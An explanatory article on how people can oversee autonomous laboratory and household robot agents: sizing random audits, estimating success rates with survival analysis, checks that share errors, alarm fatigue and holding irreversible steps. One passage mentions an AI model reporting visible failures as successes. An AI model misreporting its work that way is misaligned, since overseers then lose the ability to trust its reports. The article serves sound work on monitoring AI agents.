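Some laboratory software can already report that it has no valid result. In *Autonomous adaptive spectral analysis with an LLM agent for self-driving laboratories*, Wakabayashi and Ogawa (2026) used a language model to supervise a program that measures a property of thin films from the light they let through. The model accepts valid results unchanged. If the analysis fails in a way the model can repair, the model adjusts the settings within fixed limits and tries again. If no defensible value exists, it returns "not a number". This is useful because the laboratory uses the results to choose its next experiment, and a made-up value would look like any other measurement.

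### How many results to audit

Few overseers can check every result. The A-Lab ran 353 experiments in those 17 days, about 21 a day. Suppose an expert needed half an hour to examine each X-ray pattern. Checking them all would take more than ten hours a day. Overseers can instead audit a random sample.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate is $p$. The chance that $n$ randomly chosen tasks all turn out to be fine is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that $n$ clean audits leave open at 95% confidence:

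$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient has been harmed.

| Audits, all clean | Exact limit | $3/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 20 | 13.9% | 15% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

After 60 clean audits, the agent may still fail in up to about 5% of its tasks. This figure is an upper limit, not the probable failure rate. An agent that fails 5% of the time would pass 60 audits in a row slightly less than one time in twenty. If one of the 60 audits finds a failure, the limit rises to about 7.7%.

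If each audit takes half an hour, an expert needs 30 hours for 60 audits and 150 hours for 300. Comparing two robots takes even more effort. According to the survey *Physical AI* (2026), reliably distinguishing a 60% success rate from a 70% one requires about 356 trials of each robot.

The formula works only if the audits are a fair sample of what the overseer wants to know about. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) points out that when an AI system releases some answers without review, experts can estimate the error rate of those answers only by evaluating answers the system would release. An overseer who plans to accept every "done" report should therefore draw the sample from the "done" reports. The agent shouldn't know in advance which tasks will be audited.

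The tasks also need to be independent. Checking sixty plates from one wash is closer to one audit than to sixty, because a blocked spray arm would leave many of them dirty at once. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials that share a setup or an operator may be related in the same way.

The value of a clean audit also depends on what the audit can detect. The medical guide *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking, whenever a study reports no harm, how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they followed and for how long. If an audit finds only half of all leaks, 60 clean audits are still consistent with a leak rate of nearly 10%. If the auditor looks under the cabinet an hour after each wash, even 1,000 clean audits are poor evidence about leaks that take a week to appear.

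#### When a good record justifies less checking

An overseer may want to stop reviewing an agent after enough clean results. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) examines this for software agents that need permission to run commands, and most of its arguments also apply to robots.

A robot's record may reflect its reviewer's work. If a person checks each of the robot's plans and rejects the bad ones, the plans that go ahead have a good record partly because of that person, and the failure rate may rise once the reviews stop. The paper does not identify a way to correct for this from the record alone. An overseer could instead let the robot carry out some harmless tasks without review and audit the results afterwards.

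Another problem is the amount of work. To limit the possible failure rate to 5%, the paper's rule requires 59 approvals in a row, and a single rejection resets the count to zero. If the agent fails 5% of the time, a person can expect to review about 392 actions before the reviews end. For a task that comes up once a week, that would take more than seven years.

Even a low failure rate can also lead to failures over many actions. At a rate of 0.5%, an agent that performs 1,000 actions will fail five times on average and has a 99.3% chance of failing at least once. The paper therefore continues reviews of actions that nobody can undo, however many have succeeded, because "no clean record makes an unrecoverable action recoverable".

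### Success rates while some results are pending

Auditors of slow effects also have to decide how to count tasks whose outcomes are still unknown. Suppose a robot has carried out 100 tasks. The outcomes of 60 are known, including six failures, and the other 40 are pending.

Counting the pending tasks as successes gives a success rate of 94%. Leaving them out gives 54 of 60, or 90%. The 94% figure is too high if any of the pending tasks will fail. The 90% figure is a fair estimate if every outcome becomes known after the same delay, as with a two-hour wash, because the finished tasks are then just the older ones. But if successes and failures take different amounts of time to appear, both figures can be wrong.

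A robot might move 100 dishwashers, with each move counted as a success if the floor stays dry for a week. A leak can appear on any day, but a success can't be confirmed until the week ends. After three days, the only known outcomes would be failures, so leaving out the pending machines would give a success rate of zero.

Survival analysis, a set of methods that medical researchers use for this kind of data, counts each task for as long as somebody has observed it. Suppose the robot moved 57 of the machines more than a week ago and 43 three days ago. The calculation has three steps:

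1. In the first three days, five of the 100 machines leaked, so 95% stayed dry.
2. Of the 57 older machines, 55 were still dry after three days. One of them leaked later that week, so 54 of 55, or 98.2%, stayed dry for the rest of it.
3. Multiplying the two gives 95% × 98.2% = 93.3%.

This is the Kaplan–Meier method. The 40 newer machines that are still dry count in the first step and then drop out. Statisticians call them "censored", meaning their outcome lies beyond the last observation.

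With laboratory cultures, the error can go the other way. A robot may see growth after a day, but it can't declare a culture a failure until the one-week deadline. Suppose 40 cultures are a week old and 60 are a day old. After one day, 34 of the 100 had grown. Of the 26 week-old cultures that had not grown by then, 20 grew later and six never did. The estimated failure rate is 66% × 6/26, or about 15%.

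| Same totals: 60 known outcomes, 6 failures, 40 pending | Pending counted as successes | Pending left out | Survival estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaks | 94% | 90% | 93% |
| Cultures | 94% | 90% | 85% |

Epidemiologists faced both problems early in the COVID-19 pandemic. *Communicating the Risk of Death from Novel Coronavirus Disease (COVID-19)* explains that dividing deaths by all known cases usually made the disease look less deadly than it was, because many patients had only just fallen ill. *A novel comprehensive metric to assess effectiveness of COVID-19 testing* reports that dividing deaths by finished cases could make it look too deadly, because few cases had finished and some countries didn't record recoveries promptly.

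Roboticists have begun to use survival analysis too. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) measured how long robots took to move objects from one bin to another. An attempt counted as censored if time ran out while the robot was still working, and as one that would never succeed if the robot had dropped the object where it couldn't recover it. Each attempt lasted minutes at most, so applying the method to delays of days is an extrapolation, although medicine has used it for much longer delays.

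#### What can go wrong with the correction

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the reason an observation ends is unrelated to the outcome, as Satagopan, Ben-Porat and colleagues (2004) point out in *A note on competing risks in survival data analysis*. If owners switch off dishwashers that sound wrong, the machines that drop out are the ones most likely to leak, and the estimate will be too optimistic.

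Sometimes another event makes the outcome impossible. *Statistical analysis of arthroplasty register data* gives an example of five patients with hip replacements. Three need a second operation, and the other two die before they need one. Only 60% have a second operation, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate is 100%, because it assumes that the two who died would also have needed one. For a robot, the equivalent might be a plumber replacing a hose before it can leak. A method called cumulative incidence avoids this overestimate, as long as the overseer records such cases as separate events and not as pending tasks.

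The older tasks must also resemble the newer ones. If the developer updated the robot's software three days ago, the later behavior of the older machines may be a poor guide to the newer ones.

The arithmetic takes little effort because it requires a start time, an end time and a reason for every task, which the agent can record automatically. However, it can't make up for a small sample. With six failures among 60 finished tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate runs from about 80% to 96%, which is wider than the gap between 90% and 94%.

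### Checks that share the same errors

A neural network, a second program, and later the scientists themselves checked the A-Lab's results, all using the same X-ray data. The scientists could correct the software's mistakes in reading the data, and they found that four compounds were ambiguous, but they couldn't recover information the X-rays hadn't captured. Leeman and colleagues note that many chemical societies expect authors who report a new material to measure its composition as well as its structure. Measuring composition takes another instrument and often a purer sample, since most methods give only an average over everything in the powder.

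Suppose each of two checkers misses 10% of failures. If their mistakes are independent, both will miss only 1% of failures. But if half of each checker's misses come from a blind spot in a camera they share, both will miss about 5.3% of failures, so the second checker will catch only about half of what the first one missed.

A checker can share several things with the agent it checks:

| Shared | Error that both can make | More independent check |
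|---|---|---|
| Camera | Neither image shows that a plug is loose | Pull gently on the plug, or test for current |
| Model | Both mistake a shadow for a clean plate | A person, or a model with different training |
| Criterion | Both accept "the cycle ended" as "the dishes are clean" | The person who asked for the dishes |
| Records | Both inspect the wrong sample tube | Read the label on the tube itself |

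A human overseer's check isn't automatically independent of the robot's. An overseer who looks only at the robot's photographs can see only what its camera captured, and one who reads the robot's conclusion first may be swayed by it, as model judges are.

A check that isn't fully independent of the agent can still be worthwhile if it takes few resources. A fresh copy of GPT-6 Astra caught most of the visible failures that the same model had reported as successes, so the images were good enough to detect those failures. Independent checks take more resources, and an overseer can save them for outcomes that matter most or that the first kind of check can't settle.

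### What overseers can realistically watch

In 2026, the A-Lab still needed people at night. Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* reports that when a rack jams or a sample spills, the robots stop and a sleeping graduate student receives an email and a Slack message, logs in from bed and looks through the cameras. This works for faults that stop the machines, but a misread X-ray pattern would not stop them or wake anyone, and the laboratory would use the mistaken result to choose its next experiments.

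There are good reasons to doubt that people can fill this gap by watching closely. In *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026) recall the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 argument that automation leaves people to watch for rare and serious failures while they lose the practice needed to handle them. They also cite Mica Endsley's more recent argument that more capable AI is harder to understand and therefore harder to monitor. Neither argument includes an estimate of how often overseers miss failures, which probably varies a great deal between jobs.

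An overseer's employer can measure how often the overseer misses failures by planting some. A company that supervises dishwashing robots could add 20 sets of photographs, each showing a dirty plate, to the overseer's normal queue. If the overseer catches all 20, the same formula as before gives an upper bound of about 14% on the share of failures missed. Preparing and reviewing the photographs takes time, and the company has to make sure that no customer receives a false alert.

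The number of requests matters too. *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* reports that a software agent installing 53 add-ons triggered 170 interruptions, or 3.2 per add-on. Letting routine commands run unattended would have removed 145 of them, leaving about one for every two add-ons. The paper also repeats a warning from the developers of the agent software OpenClaw that when requests arrive faster than users can read them, users switch to unattended mode and then read none. Fewer requests don't guarantee careful reading, and when routine commands run unattended, errors in them go unreviewed.

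#### Displays and alarms

For slow effects, a list of pending outcomes is more useful than a live view of the robot. Each entry should show when the action started, when its effect should appear, the deadline, and the age of the latest evidence. Overdue checks should be at the top, followed by the outcomes that leave the overseer the least time to act. The dishwasher entry would stay near the bottom until 9:25, then move to the top if the robot hadn't opened the door. The software that detects overdue checks should run separately from the robot, because a robot that has lost power can't report a missed check.

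Alarms need stricter limits. Suppose an overseer is responsible for 1,000 tasks a week, of which 20 fail. An alarm that detects 90% of failures but also goes off in 5% of successful tasks will sound 67 times, and only 18 will be real. An overseer who spends five minutes on each alarm will lose more than four hours a week to false ones and may start to ignore them. Operators at Three Mile Island also had trouble with too many alarms.

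Reserving alarms for cases where somebody can still prevent harm can limit their number. For example, a leak would trigger an alarm at night, while a greasy plate would go on the morning list. The overseer would then learn of minor failures later. Raising the threshold for every alarm would also reduce their number, but it would miss more of the serious failures.

#### Holding the next step

When an overseer can't get an answer sooner, they can often delay whatever depends on it, as NASA planned to do after its rover sealed an empty tube on Mars. A laboratory could keep the rest of a sample until someone has confirmed the result, and a home robot could leave the old hose in the cupboard until the new one has stayed dry for a week.

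Holding every step for a check would halt a fast laboratory, so it makes sense to separate steps that people can reverse from those they can't. The A-Lab's software keeps a database of reactions it has observed and uses it to skip recipes whose results it can predict. If an entry is based on a wrong reading, the laboratory may skip a recipe that would have worked. The team can undo this fairly easily if the database records which measurement each entry came from, so experiments can continue while the check is pending.

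A discovery is hard to take back once it has been announced. Measuring 41 powders with a second technique might have delayed the A-Lab's paper by weeks or months, and a rival group might have published first, but the correction took more than two years.
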